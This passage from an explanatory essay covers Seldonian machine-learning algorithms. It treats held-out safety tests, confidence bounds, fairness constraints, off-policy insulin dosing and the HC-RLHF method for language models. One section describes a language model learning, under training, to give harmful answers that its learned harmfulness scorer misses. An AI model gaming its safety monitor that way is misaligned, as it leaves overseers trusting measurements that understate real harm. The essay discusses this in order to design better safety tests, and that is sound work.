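The most accurate line on D₁ would be a bad candidate for the employer, since its gap is about 0.67 and it would fail almost every time. Step 2 therefore predicts the result of the safety test for each model it considers and looks for the most accurate model that should pass. In the t-based version, a model qualifies if

average₁ + 2t × s₁/√|D₂| ≤ 0.

The average and standard deviation of the estimates of g come from D₁, because the records in D₂ are off limits. The formula does use the number of those records, written |D₂|, because the width of the real bound will depend on it.

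The factor of 2 makes the prediction pessimistic to offset the optimizer's curse in the search on D₁. Chittepu and colleagues inflate their bound for the same reason. In the hospital's case, with 1,000 tumours in D₂, the uninflated formula would admit networks that miss up to 8.5% of tumours in D₁, while the inflated one would admit only those that miss up to 7.3%. A network with a true miss rate of 8.5% passes the t-based safety test about half the time, while one with a true miss rate of 7.3% passes about 93% of the time.

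UMass Amherst calls the doubling a "hack". It doesn't affect the guarantee, which comes from the safety test alone, but it can make the algorithm give up more accuracy than necessary. Some caution is still useful, because a candidate further inside the limit needs much less data to pass. With Hoeffding's inequality, D₂ must contain almost 15,000 tumours for a network that misses 9% of them to pass, but only 600 for one that misses 5%.

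NDLR turns the rule into a score that a standard search can minimise. If a line is predicted to pass, its score is its mean squared error on D₁. If it is predicted to fail, its score is b² plus the amount by which the predicted bound exceeds ε. No squared error is larger than b², so a line predicted to pass always scores lower than one predicted to fail. When every line the search is considering is predicted to fail, those with predicted bounds closer to ε still score lower. This search is the slowest part of the algorithm, and Thomas and colleagues say the computation it needs could be a concern with very large data sets.

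How to divide the data is an open question. If D₁ is too small, the candidate is poor or its predicted result is unreliable, and if D₂ is too small, the bound is too wide for good candidates to pass. NDLR has only a few numbers to fit, so it can put 80% of the data in D₂. Cutting that share to 50% would widen the bound's margin by about a quarter. A neural network with millions of weights may need the larger D₁ despite the wider margin. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* suggests letting candidate selection take records from D₂ one at a time and looking for the best moment to stop.

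### Several limits, and limits written as formulas

NDLR handles only one kind of limit. Thomas and colleagues also describe a general version, in which the user supplies a function ĝ that turns each record into an estimate of g. The estimates must be right on average, though any single one can be far off. For the hospital, ĝ would be 0.9 for a missed tumour and −0.1 for a detected one. The average of these values is the miss rate minus 0.1.

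UMass Amherst describes a method for users who can't write down a formula but can recognise a bad outcome. The user labels outcomes from both the new model and the one in use, with 1 for unacceptable and 0 for acceptable, and ĝ is the difference between the labels. The algorithm then has at most probability δ of returning a model that produces bad outcomes more often than the one in use.

When there are several limits, the safety test uses the same D₂ to compute a bound for each one and returns the candidate only if every bound is zero or below. As the previous section showed, the user does not need to lower δ to account for the extra limits. But each extra limit gives a good candidate another chance to fail. If it passes each of five tests 90% of the time, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 59% of the time.

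Some combinations of limits are impossible to satisfy. In the résumé example, an employer might ask for a gap of at most 0.1 between the groups' average errors and also between their average predictions. The first limit requires a line with a slope close to 1, and the second requires a slope close to 0. The algorithm should return NSF here, whereas other fairness methods would return a line anyway. Thomas and colleagues count this as an advantage. But the algorithm would also return NSF if the limits were compatible and there was too little data. UMass Amherst lists explaining why the algorithm returned NSF among the open problems.

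Other limits have no suitable ĝ. US regulators have long used an "80% rule" for hiring, under which the lower of two groups' selection rates should be at least 80% of the higher. A ratio of two averages is not an average over records, so no function of single records estimates it correctly. For such limits, Stephen Giguere, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, proposed that the designer prepare a list of simple quantities, called *base variables*, such as the error rate for men or the selection rate for women. The user types a formula that combines them, and the algorithm computes a bound for the whole formula.

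Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, show what this is like in practice. To keep the selection rates of men and women within 15 points of each other, the user enters

abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0

and a value for δ, where PR stands for the positive rate, the share of people for whom the model gives a positive answer. A graphical interface lets the user build the formula from blocks instead of typing it.

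To find the bound, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each base variable and carries the intervals through the formula one operation at a time. Suppose the interval is 0.40 to 0.46 for men and 0.37 to 0.42 for women. The difference is at least 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02 and at most 0.46 − 0.37 = 0.09, so its absolute value is between 0 and 0.09. Subtracting 0.15 gives −0.15 to −0.06. The upper end is below zero, so the model passes. Because all the intervals have to hold at once, δ is divided among their ends. Two base variables with two ends each give δ/4 per end.

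This convenience requires more data because the method assumes that the worst values of all the base variables occur together. For two groups of equal size and spread, the margin on the difference is about 1.6 times as wide as when the algorithm pairs people and bounds the difference directly, as NDLR does. Matching the direct method takes about 2.6 times as much data. The bounds are even looser for formulas that use the same variable twice. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.5, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −0.1 and 0.1, although it is always zero. A designer can avoid some of this looseness by adding common combinations to the list of base variables.

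### Testing a decision policy on old records

To test a predictor, the algorithm applies it to the records in D₂ and counts the errors. This doesn't work for a policy that makes decisions, such as how much insulin a patient should inject. The records show only what happened after the old policy's doses, and a new policy would have chosen different ones.

*Importance sampling* corrects for the difference by weighting each recorded outcome by the probability of the decision under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy chose a high dose at random on 20% of days and a low dose on the other 80%. Over 1,000 days, low blood sugar occurred on 20 of the 200 high-dose days and 16 of the 800 low-dose days. A new policy would choose the high dose on 60% of days, so high-dose days get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and low-dose days get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimate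 for the new policy is (20 × 3 + 16 × 0.5)/1,000, or 6.8%, compared with 3.6% under the old one. The weighted outcomes are right on average, so the algorithm can use them in the same bounds as before.

The weights make those bounds wider. In this example the values can reach 3 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's inequality needs nine times as many days for the same margin. When a policy makes a series of decisions, the ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten decisions, the weight is 1,024. Large, rare weights also make the t bound unreliable, as rare misses do, because a sample that happens to contain none of them has too small a standard deviation. If the old policy never made a particular decision, weighting its data can't be used to estimate what that decision would have led to.

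In their diabetes study, Thomas and colleagues avoided the multiplication. Their algorithm draws one dosing policy at random for each day and learns which policies to draw more often, so each day needs only one ratio, however many doses the patient takes. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro worked on the bound itself in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*. They compute a confidence interval for a new policy's value by convex optimisation and report that it improves on earlier intervals in samples of limited size.

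The diabetes algorithm also does without the data split. It tests a short list of l candidates on the same records and returns the most promising one that passes. To allow for the repeated testing, each bound may fail with probability at most δ/(l + 1), where the extra one covers a bound on the old policy's performance. With nine candidates and δ = 0.05, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, which makes it about 1.6 times as wide as a single 95% bound. With 99 candidates it is twice as wide. The widening is modest when a doctor has a few ideas to compare, but the method can't handle the infinitely many lines that NDLR searches.

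RobinHood, which Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, uses the general design to learn to make one decision per person under fairness limits that the user defines. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to scale to large data sets with many variables because of both its guarantee and its black-box search, which tries out models and looks only at their scores. The objection to the search is reasonable, since trial and error becomes slow when a model has many adjustable numbers. But the proof allows any search, and Chittepu and colleagues train their language models with gradient methods. The objection to the guarantee is weaker, because the width of the bound depends on the number of records in D₂ and the spread of the values, and adding adjustable numbers to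 a model doesn't necessarily make either worse.

### What rules out an algorithm that always refuses?

An algorithm that always returns NSF never breaks a limit. If δ is 0.05, an algorithm that ignores its data, returns an arbitrary model in 5% of runs and returns NSF in the rest also meets the guarantee, because it breaks a limit in at most 5% of runs. Only a low score f counts against either algorithm. Thomas and colleagues leave it to the designer to choose an f that gives a low score to an algorithm that always returns NSF. NDLR's objective is the average squared error of the returned line, so the designer has to assign a squared error to NSF, which has no line to measure.

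In practice, the algorithm limits refusals mainly through candidate selection, which searches for models that should pass. A proof that the algorithm is *consistent* would be better. A consistent algorithm will almost certainly return a model, given enough data, whenever an acceptable one exists. UMass Amherst says the group has proved this for a Seldonian algorithm designed to make the proof possible. Whether the simpler t-based algorithm in the group's tutorial is consistent remains an open question. Even with a proof of consistency, a user wouldn't know how much data is enough.

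Counting NSF as safe is an assumption. It is reasonable when something acceptable is already in place, such as the doctor's existing dosing rule, because the deployer can keep using it. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that some applications require a decision even when the algorithm returns NSF, and that their approach may not be viable there.

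## What must the user still decide?

A Seldonian algorithm does the statistics, but the user must decide what to measure, where to set the limit, how large a δ to accept, and which data represent the people the model will affect. Someone must also decide what happens if the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF).

### What to measure

In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, a press release about the 2019 paper, Thomas gives the example of asking an insulin pump's learning algorithm not to make changes "that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia", or dangerously low blood sugar. Any doctor could make that request, but the algorithm needs it as a formula, and several formulas fit.

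The measure that Thomas and colleagues used in their main experiment adds a penalty of (108 − G)²/1623 for each minute that blood sugar is at a level G below the target of 108 mg/dL. The day's score is the average penalty over all minutes. Squaring sensibly makes deep lows count for more than shallow ones. But the penalty starts just under 108, whereas the paper counts only levels of 70 or below as hypoglycaemia. An hour at 54 adds as much to the score as nine hours at 90, which is not hypoglycaemia, so the score does not measure how often hypoglycaemia occurs.

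Suppose a patient's current dosing rule leaves their blood glucose at 90 for ten hours a day and never lower. A new rule removes those ten hours but causes one hour a day at 54. The score falls from 0.083 to 0.075, so with enough data the new rule would pass the safety test, even though it introduces daily hypoglycaemia. This did not happen in Thomas and colleagues' simulations, where time at or below 70 fell along with the score, but the user would still need to know that the formula allows it.

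Thomas and colleagues also tried the share of the day spent at or below 70, which is closer to what the press release describes. This measure treats a reading of 69 the same as one of 40, and the algorithm needed more data before it returned new policies, probably because so few minutes fall in that range. They leave the choice of measure to practitioners, along with harder choices, such as whether to accept slightly more mild hypoglycaemia in exchange for much less high blood sugar, and how much more counts as slight.

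### Is a limit easier to choose than a penalty weight?

The user must choose a weight λ for the penalty method, or a limit ε for a Seldonian algorithm. Thomas and colleagues argue that ε is easier to choose because it is in units the user already understands. If a university predicts students' grades, ε is a difference in grade points. They write that the scale of λ depends on the model's mean squared error, which the user usually doesn't know.

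The gap that a given λ produces depends on the population, as in the résumé example. On records of 43,303 Brazilian students, a weight of 0.1 left a gap between men and women of 0.26 grade points, and a weight of 1 left a gap of 0.04. Nobody could have predicted those gaps from the weights alone. A limit of 0.05 grade points, by contrast, describes the result the user wants. This difference doesn't come from the unit, because squared error is in squared grade points and the gap is in grade points, so λ is in grade points too.

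The argument works for grades, but it is weaker for choosing how large a limit to set, even in a familiar unit. In their classification experiments, Thomas and colleagues allowed the share of positive predictions to differ by up to 0.15 between men and women, and they say they chose their tolerances for illustration. Hoag and colleagues use the same 0.15 in their worked example for the Seldonian Toolkit. If a bank approves 75% of men, that limit lets it approve as few as 60% of women, which just meets the 80% rule. If it approves 20% of men, it may approve as few as 5% of women, a quarter of the men's rate. A user therefore needs a rough idea of the approval rates to tell how strict 0.15 is.

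The blood-sugar score is a harder test, because its unit means nothing to most people. A limit of 0.05 would allow about 40 minutes a day at 54, or six hours at 90. To choose a limit, a doctor would have to work through examples like these, which is the kind of extra analysis the framework is supposed to spare them. Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each new policy with the current one and requiring only that the score not get worse, so the doctor doesn't have to set ε. This works well where a tolerable policy is already in use. But the formula still counts nine hours at 90 as equal to one hour at 54, and whoever wrote the formula chose that ratio, so the penalty weight has in effect moved into g.

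### How much risk, and whose data?

There is no formula for choosing δ. Thomas and colleagues use 0.05 for both student grades and insulin, although in the insulin study they describe it as a small value chosen because safety is critical. Hoag and colleagues mention 0.001 as a value a user could require. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 while keeping the same margin takes about 2.3 times as much data with Hoeffding's inequality and 3.5 times as much with the t bound. A user who can get enough data should probably set δ by how widely the model will be used, as with the fleet of cars, rather than use 0.05 out of habit. That value comes from scientific papers, where other researchers can often correct a mistaken result later.

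The choice of data determines whom the guarantee covers. Thomas and colleagues note that people often judge insulin dosing methods by their average effect on a population, whereas their algorithm uses one patient's records and gives a guarantee for that patient. Suppose a new rule reduces the time with low blood sugar from 3% to 2% for nine patients but raises it from 3% to 10% for a tenth. The average falls to 2.8%, so the change would satisfy a guarantee based on pooled data. A guarantee for each patient would protect the tenth, but it would require enough data from each patient.

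Records can also leave out people the model will be used on. The Brazilian records contain university grades, so they cover only applicants who enrolled. A guarantee computed from them applies to future students who resemble those enrolled applicants, and it would not cover a university's use of the model to screen everyone who applies. A real employer in the position of the résumé example would have the same problem, since firms seldom observe the aptitude of people they turned down. The algorithm can't detect these omissions from the records it has.

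### Stating the constraint

The three ways of stating a constraint require different levels of expertise from the user. Typing an expression requires knowing what a false-positive rate is. Writing a function that estimates g from each record requires some programming and enough statistics to make the estimates right on average. Scoring outcomes that the user recognises as bad requires the least expertise. Thomas and colleagues say that users of their reinforcement-learning algorithm, which takes constraints in this form, need no training in statistics and have nothing to tune beyond the scores and δ.

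The algorithm also needs a list of candidate policies and data from a policy that varied its decisions. In the insulin study, a doctor would supply a range of dosing settings, and the researchers used an automatic method to divide that range into 27 candidates. A clinic would need someone to do the same.

Hoag and colleagues divide the user's job in the Seldonian Toolkit between a domain expert, such as a doctor or hiring manager, who is expected to know what counts as unsafe or unfair, and a software engineer, who builds the system. In a browser-based graphical interface, the expert can adopt or modify one of five ready-made fairness constraints, or build a new one from blocks. The engineer then writes Python code that passes the constraints, the data and a choice of model type to the *Engine*, the library that runs the algorithm. A second library, *Experiments*, runs the algorithm on data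 sets of different sizes and plots its accuracy, how often it returns a model and how often those models violate the constraints. The user can therefore estimate in advance how much data a constraint will require, though this again takes extra analysis.

*Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, the home page of the Seldonian ML project, lists beginners among the intended users, but it describes building and training a model without programming as a feature of future releases.

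No published study appears to have tested whether doctors, employers or other non-specialists can state the constraints they mean with this toolkit. The claim that Seldonian algorithms are easier for non-experts is therefore untested, though plausible. Hoag and colleagues report only that six groups of computer science graduate students were using the toolkit and giving feedback. Lacy, one of the winners of a 2023 student competition, used it in *Example* to predict the recurrence of breast cancer fairly for women before and after menopause. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* mentions a user study, but that study was about discrimination against minorities in online courses. The closest evidence concerns different software, IBM's AI Fairness 360. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes its help channel, which had 1,220 members and where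 engineers mostly asked about syntax errors and bugs. This suggests that engineers are the ones operating such tools, but the evidence is weak because people go to help channels when they have bugs.

### When the measure is not the harm

Some harms can't be measured directly, so Chittepu and colleagues trained their language models under a limit on harmfulness scores from a second network. A learned score makes both of the user's choices harder. The score can be wrong, and because its scale depends on how its designers trained the network, the user has to read scored answers to find out what a given limit allows.

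In a simpler version, the scoring network marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the user requires that at most 2% be marked harmful. Suppose the network catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones. A language model exactly at the limit then gives harmful answers about 1.1% of the time. But training rewards the language model for avoiding the mark, so it may learn to give harmful answers of a kind the network misses. If the network then catches only 30% of harmful answers, a language model at the same limit gives harmful answers about 3.4% of the time.

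Held-out data don't prevent this. The split between D₁ and D₂ protects against candidates that look good by luck, but here the same network scores both parts. Its errors therefore affect both, and more data would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

A user could instead train with the scoring network and have people judge the answers in the safety test. The proof still applies, because it holds for any method of choosing the candidate. If reviewers read 149 randomly chosen answers and find none harmful, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 2% are. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass this test only 22% of the time, so in practice reviewers would need to read roughly a thousand answers. That is expensive but probably manageable for a model that many people will use. Reviewers make mistakes too, but the model wasn't trained on their judgments, so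 training couldn't have taught it to exploit those mistakes.

In other cases the harm comes after the measurement. Thomas and colleagues list *delayed impact* among the definitions of fairness, for decisions that look fair at the time but leave a group worse off over time. Thomas's research group has since developed a method for limiting such effects when nobody knows in advance how predictions lead to them. The method needs records of how people fared later, which the user has to wait for.

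### Requests that conflict

According to UMass Amherst, Thomas chose to let users define fairness for themselves partly because one paper had listed 21 definitions. Many of them can't be satisfied at the same time.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A 500 would repay a loan, and in group B 200 would. The bank's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. This satisfies *equalised odds*, which requires equal error rates. In group A the bank approves 400 people who repay and 100 who don't, so 80% of approved applicants repay. In group B it approves 160 who repay and 160 who don't, so only 50% repay. The model therefore fails *conditional use accuracy equality*, which requires approvals to be equally reliable in both groups, and refusals too.

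In general, if a share p of a group would repay, and the model approves a fraction T of those people and F of the others, the share of approved applicants who repay is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

If p differs between the groups but T and F are the same for both, this share can be equal only when F is zero. For refusals to be equally reliable too, T must be 1, so only a model that makes no mistakes satisfies both definitions.

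Limits are less strict than exact equality, so whether two of them conflict depends on how accurately anyone can predict repayment. With T at 80%, reducing the 30-point difference to 5 points would require cutting F from 20% to about 1.4%. If the data don't allow predictions that accurate, the algorithm should nearly always return NSF.

Conflict doesn't always produce an NSF result, however. A model that approves everyone satisfies all five of the definitions that Thomas and colleagues tested, because its approval rates and error rates are the same in every group. A user who keeps adding fairness limits may get a model that passes every test but is useless to the bank, so the user should check the model's accuracy as well as its safety result.

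When the algorithm returns NSF, the user can look for the cause without using the safety data. If no model meets all the limits even on D₁, which the search can overfit, the limits probably conflict or the type of model is too simple. If some models meet them comfortably on D₁, the more likely cause is too little data.

### What to do after No Solution Found

An NSF result doesn't show that the existing system is acceptable, though the usual response is to keep it. An employer's human screeners might have a gap of 0.4 between groups, while the rejected model has a measured gap of 0.05 and a bound of 0.15. Keeping the screeners would then be worse for the disadvantaged group. If the employer has records of the screeners' judgements, it can compute the same bound for them, or ask at the start for a model that improves on them.

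Before collecting more data, a user should check which bound the algorithm used. The hospital's tumour network failed its 10% limit with Hoeffding's inequality but would have passed with the exact binomial bound. Switching adds no risk here, because any network that passes the first test also passes the second.

New data help if the candidate is really inside the limit, but the risk adds up over repeated runs. A user who plans for five runs can keep the total risk to 5% by giving each one a δ of 0.01. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues suggested that *confidence sequences* might allow an unlimited number of runs, but they left this for future work. These are bounds that remain valid however often someone looks at the growing data.

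Loosening the limit is quicker and easier to get wrong. The hospital's Hoeffding bound was 11.9%, so it can correctly report, with 95% confidence, that this network misses at most 11.9% of malignant tumours, and ask whether doctors would accept that. The statistics are sound, but a limit chosen to match the result can't rule anything out. Rerunning the algorithm with a limit of 12% is worse. The search will probably produce a different network, and the proof requires that network to be independent of the safety data, which is where the hospital got the idea of 12%. A hospital that expects to compromise should write down its fallback limits beforehand. If it fixes 10%, 11% and 12% and tests one candidate for each, the total risk is at most 3δ.

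The last option is to use a model without a guarantee. Thomas and colleagues reject dropping the constraint and fitting an ordinary model when data are scarce. They are right when the decision can wait. If it can't, the rejected candidate may still be the best choice available, since NSF means only that the data didn't show it to be safe. A deployer who uses it should treat it as a model that failed its test, and tell the people relying on it that it failed.

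### Has the burden moved?

The framework does not protect against harms the user never considered, as Thomas and colleagues concede, and their insulin study contains a mild example. The constraint covered only low blood sugar, and the new policies left the simulated patient with slightly more time at high levels. They reply, fairly, that nobody had instructed the algorithm to avoid this. When they replaced the constraint with one on time at high levels, the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. They then checked all 27 candidates and found that each one either broke the new limit or did worse on the main objective. For this patient, less low blood sugar meant more high blood sugar, and a doctor who had considered only low blood sugar would have received a new policy without learning of that trade-off.

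The user no longer has to find λ, allow for sampling error or judge whether a test result is good enough, tasks that people without statistical training do badly. It was always the doctor's job to decide how much hypoglycaemia is too much, but the framework requires the doctor to do so explicitly and in advance. That is an improvement, although it may not feel like less work.

Some of the remaining decisions, though, do not suit a domain expert. The user may have to recognise that a score rewards the wrong thing, that the records leave out rejected applicants, or that NSF reflects a conflict between limits. This takes much the same skill as the analysis the algorithm now does. A hiring manager can avoid most of that work by picking one of the toolkit's five ready-made constraints, but this means accepting someone else's definition of fairness.

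## How have such algorithms done in experiments?

Most of the evidence comes from one group of collaborators. Philip Thomas is an author of all three main studies, which cover student grades and simulated insulin dosing (2019), single decisions about people such as loans (2019), and language models (2025). When these researchers counted violations of the user's limit, they found few or none. The amount of data the algorithms needed before they returned a model varied far more than the violation rate did.

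### Job applicants and students

Thomas and colleagues first used the invented job applicants again to test NDLR, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, and QNDLR, its t-based version. They asked for a gap of at most 0.1 at δ = 0.05 and ran 200 trials at each of many sample sizes. NDLR never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line in more than half the trials. QNDLR needed about 10,000, and its failure rate stayed below 5%.

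The figure for NDLR is close to the 266,000 that Hoeffding's formula gives for a line with no measured gap. The figure for QNDLR is about five times what the t formula gives, because a real candidate rarely has a measured gap of zero. With 10,000 applicants, QNDLR chooses its line using 2,000 of them, which is enough to estimate the gap only to within about 0.045. The margin in the safety test takes up another 0.044 of the permitted 0.1, so many reasonable candidates fail.

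Both versions had a higher squared error than ordinary least squares, because any line with a small gap must have a higher error in this population. Penalised regression always returned a line, but many of its lines from small samples were unfair, even with a weight that gave about the right gap on average.

The real data came from 43,303 Brazilian students. The task was to use a student's scores on nine entrance exams to predict their average grade over three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average errors for men and women were allowed to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, again with δ = 0.05.

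| Method | Gap in average error (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.28 against women |
| Neural network | 0.27 against women |
| Random forest | 0.27 against women |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.26 against women |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 0.04 against women |
| QNDLR | 0.03 against men |
| QNDLR with penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.03 against men |
| QNDLR with penalty, weight 1 | 0.01 against men |

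The weight of 0.1 caused no harm in QNDLR. The constraint slightly increased the squared error. Thomas and colleagues caution that their algorithm did not predict every student's grades more accurately.

QNDLR returned a model in all 43,303 runs, but these runs amount to little more than a single trial. In each run, the researchers left out one student, trained on the rest and predicted the missing grade, so any two training sets shared all but one of their students. The runs give a good estimate of the gap on this data set, but they can't show how often the algorithm would fail on new samples.

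The experiment also used only the approximate, t-based guarantee. If predictions and grades both lie between 0 and 4, the difference between two errors can range from −8 to 8. Without the approximation, NDLR's margin would be at least 0.17 with this many students, more than three times the limit. Even a line with no measured gap would need data on about 470,000 students to pass. Few universities have that many records, so a user with a limit this tight would have to accept the approximation or find a sharper bound.

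### Five definitions of fairness

Thomas and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0. They applied five definitions of fairness, one at a time, with δ = 0.05.

| Definition | What it compares between men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Rates of positive predictions, as a ratio | At least 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | Rates of positive predictions, as a difference | At most 0.15 |
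| Equal opportunity | False-negative rates | At most 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | False-positive rates | At most 0.20 |
| Equalised odds | Both error rates | At most 0.35 |

Some of these limits are loose. For example, the equal opportunity limit would allow a classifier to wrongly turn down 10% of capable men and 30% of capable women. Tighter limits would have needed more data.

The experiment had 250 trials for each training set size. Each trial used a newly drawn training set and evaluated the classifier on a larger set drawn from the remaining students. This tests the guarantee much better than leaving out one student at a time, because the training sets differ substantially. The failure rate stayed below 5% for both the strict and the t-based algorithm, at every size and under all five definitions. If the true rate had been 5%, some of these results would have exceeded it by chance,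 so the true rate was probably well below 5%.

With little data, the algorithms often returned No Solution Found (NSF), and some of the models they did return were inaccurate. With enough data they returned models consistently, with accuracy close to that of the best alternatives, which were often unfair.

Those alternatives included two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Each broke the limits for some definitions and sample sizes. Part of this comparison is unfair, because neither method was designed for all five definitions. The version of Fairlearn tested supported only demographic parity and equalised odds, so the researchers had it enforce equalised odds in place of the other three. Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact, which it controls indirectly by limiting the covariance between group and prediction. The results are more informative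 for the definitions each method was designed to handle. When trained on small samples, Fairlearn often broke the limit on demographic parity, and Fairness Constraints often broke the limit on disparate impact.

Even in that experiment, only the Seldonian algorithms could decline to return a model. Both rivals return one every time, however little data they have. A careful user of Fairlearn would test its model on held-out data and discard it if it failed, but the experiment didn't include this check. The results are therefore stronger evidence for having a safety test than for the way the Seldonian algorithms choose candidates. Thomas and colleagues suggest using Fairlearn as a component of a Seldonian algorithm.

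### Insulin for simulated patients

In the insulin study, the algorithm adjusted a *bolus calculator*, which calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. The calculator has two settings. CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that a unit of insulin covers, and CF controls the correction for current blood sugar. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 8.5 adds about 7.1 units to the dose, and a CR of 11 adds about 5.5.

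The patient was adult number 3 in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times. The doctor's assumed ranges were 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the calculator drew a new pair of settings from them every day. The algorithm then looked for a narrower range that would improve overall control without increasing the score for low blood sugar, with δ = 0.05.

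Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials. Their algorithm returned its first new policies after about a month of data, and with about 180 days it returned one every time. None of those policies increased the low-blood-sugar score, and all improved the main objective. The comparison algorithm chose among the same 27 candidate policies without the constraint. It always returned one, but with little data the policy it chose often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised that.

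The guarantee added little delay in this experiment. The unconstrained algorithm needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its policies were safe, and the Seldonian algorithm began returning policies frequently at about the same point. The benefit was also limited, because after 75 days either algorithm would usually have served this patient well. But a doctor using the unconstrained algorithm would have had no way of knowing that 75 days was enough.

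The baseline was also fairly easy to beat. "No increase in low blood sugar" means no increase compared with settings drawn at random each day from the doctor's range, which included settings that cause frequent hypoglycaemia. Thomas and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a patient whose settings are already right needs no algorithm. This is reasonable, but the patient still has to live through data collection, including days on the bad settings. The violation rate covers only what happens after the algorithm returns a policy, but a clinical trial would also have to cover the months before that.

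In further runs, the algorithm worked for all ten of the simulator's adults, although the same starting ranges suited some of them poorly. With a different and wider starting range, it reduced time at both low and high blood sugar, so the trade-off in the main experiment is not inevitable.

To make its estimates less noisy, the algorithm used a model of a second simulated patient who responded similarly to the first. Such a model may be harder to obtain in a clinic. The second patient's best settings would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the first, so the algorithm used the model only to reduce noise. Without the model, results were slightly weaker and unsafe policies somewhat more common, though still well below 5%. A harder problem is that no number of simulated trials can show whether a simulator captures exercise, illness and misjudged meals. Thomas and colleagues call their applications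 proofs of principle and say that nobody should use the dosing algorithm as it stands.

### Single decisions about people

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood, which learns from records of past decisions, on a tutoring system. According to UMass Amherst, they also tested it on loan approval and predicting criminal recidivism.

A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper by Metevier and colleagues relied too much on the word "fair", when its real contribution was ensuring that a model had certain statistical properties. The same criticism could apply to the student experiments, where a low violation rate means that the classifiers satisfied a formula that may not amount to fairness.

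Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later compared RobinHood with their own method in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*. They converted three public data sets into decision problems in which the algorithm earns a reward of 1 for picking the right category and 0 otherwise. The constraint limited the difference in average reward between two groups, such as men and women. They repeated each experiment 30 times, with three ways of generating the past decisions.

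| Data set | People | Limit | Reward from random choice | Reward without a constraint | RobinHood's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,759 | 0.05 or 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Student performance | 2,392 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Drug consumption | 1,876 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.46–0.53 | 0.12–0.20 |

The Johns Hopkins researchers conclude that RobinHood can be overly conservative, especially under a small limit. It lost at most four points of reward on the income data, the largest set, and between 10 and 18 on the student data.

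The drug results are worse than guessing, so they need a different explanation. Choosing at random would earn about 0.25 in both groups, with no gap, so fairness can't require a reward as low as 0.12. A likely cause is that RobinHood's search, like NDLR's, minimizes only the bound on the gap when no policy looks able to pass the safety test. A policy that is nearly always wrong gets rewards that are nearly all zero, and this low variation can make the bound smaller. So the search may have found policies that treated both groups equally badly.

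An algorithm that applied the safety test properly should have returned NSF on most of those runs. The researchers trained on 70% of the data, or about 1,300 people. Even if all of them had gone into the safety test, half in each group, and the past outcomes had needed no reweighting, a policy with a reward of 0.25 and no measured gap would have had a t bound of about 0.04 at δ = 0.05, above the limit of 0.03.

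The comparison gives average rewards and gaps, but no rate of NSF. In five of the 15 settings, RobinHood's average gap was above the limit. In one of the income settings it averaged 0.095 against a limit of 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.011, so most of those runs must have broken the limit. That would not happen with a working safety test and a small δ. Either the guarantee failed badly or, more probably, the researchers recorded the best policy the search had found whether or not it passed the test. Their own method, which offers no probability guarantee, kept rewards close to the unconstrained level and had an average gap above the limit in six of the 15 settings.

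This is useful independent evidence about the drawbacks of RobinHood's search on small data sets, but an imperfect test of its guarantee.

### Language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the framework to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard way of training a language model to give answers people prefer. They built on an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which uses human comparisons of answers to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero.

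Their method, high-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), makes two changes. It adds the held-out safety test, and it trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × s ≤ τ.

Here s is the standard deviation of the cost scores, and τ is the user's limit, which is zero in Safe RLHF. The factor K allows for error in estimating the average:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n.

B is the number of samples in a training batch, n is the number of prompts in the safety test, and t is the value from Student's t-test. The multipliers 4 and 2 came from experiment. During training, the algorithm raises the penalty on cost when the model breaks this constraint and lowers it when the model satisfies the constraint with a margin, so the user need not choose a penalty weight.

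The pessimism makes the target margin in training at least 20 times as wide as the safety test requires. With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 prompts, the test requires the average cost to be only about 0.02 standard deviations below the limit. Training used four processors with 32 answers each, so K is about 0.5 if B counts all the answers and about 1 if it counts those on a single processor.

The safety test doesn't alter a model that passes it, so any difference in answer quality between HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF must come from the training, where HC-RLHF had the stricter target. A user of Safe RLHF could also set a stricter target, but wouldn't know how strict it needed to be.

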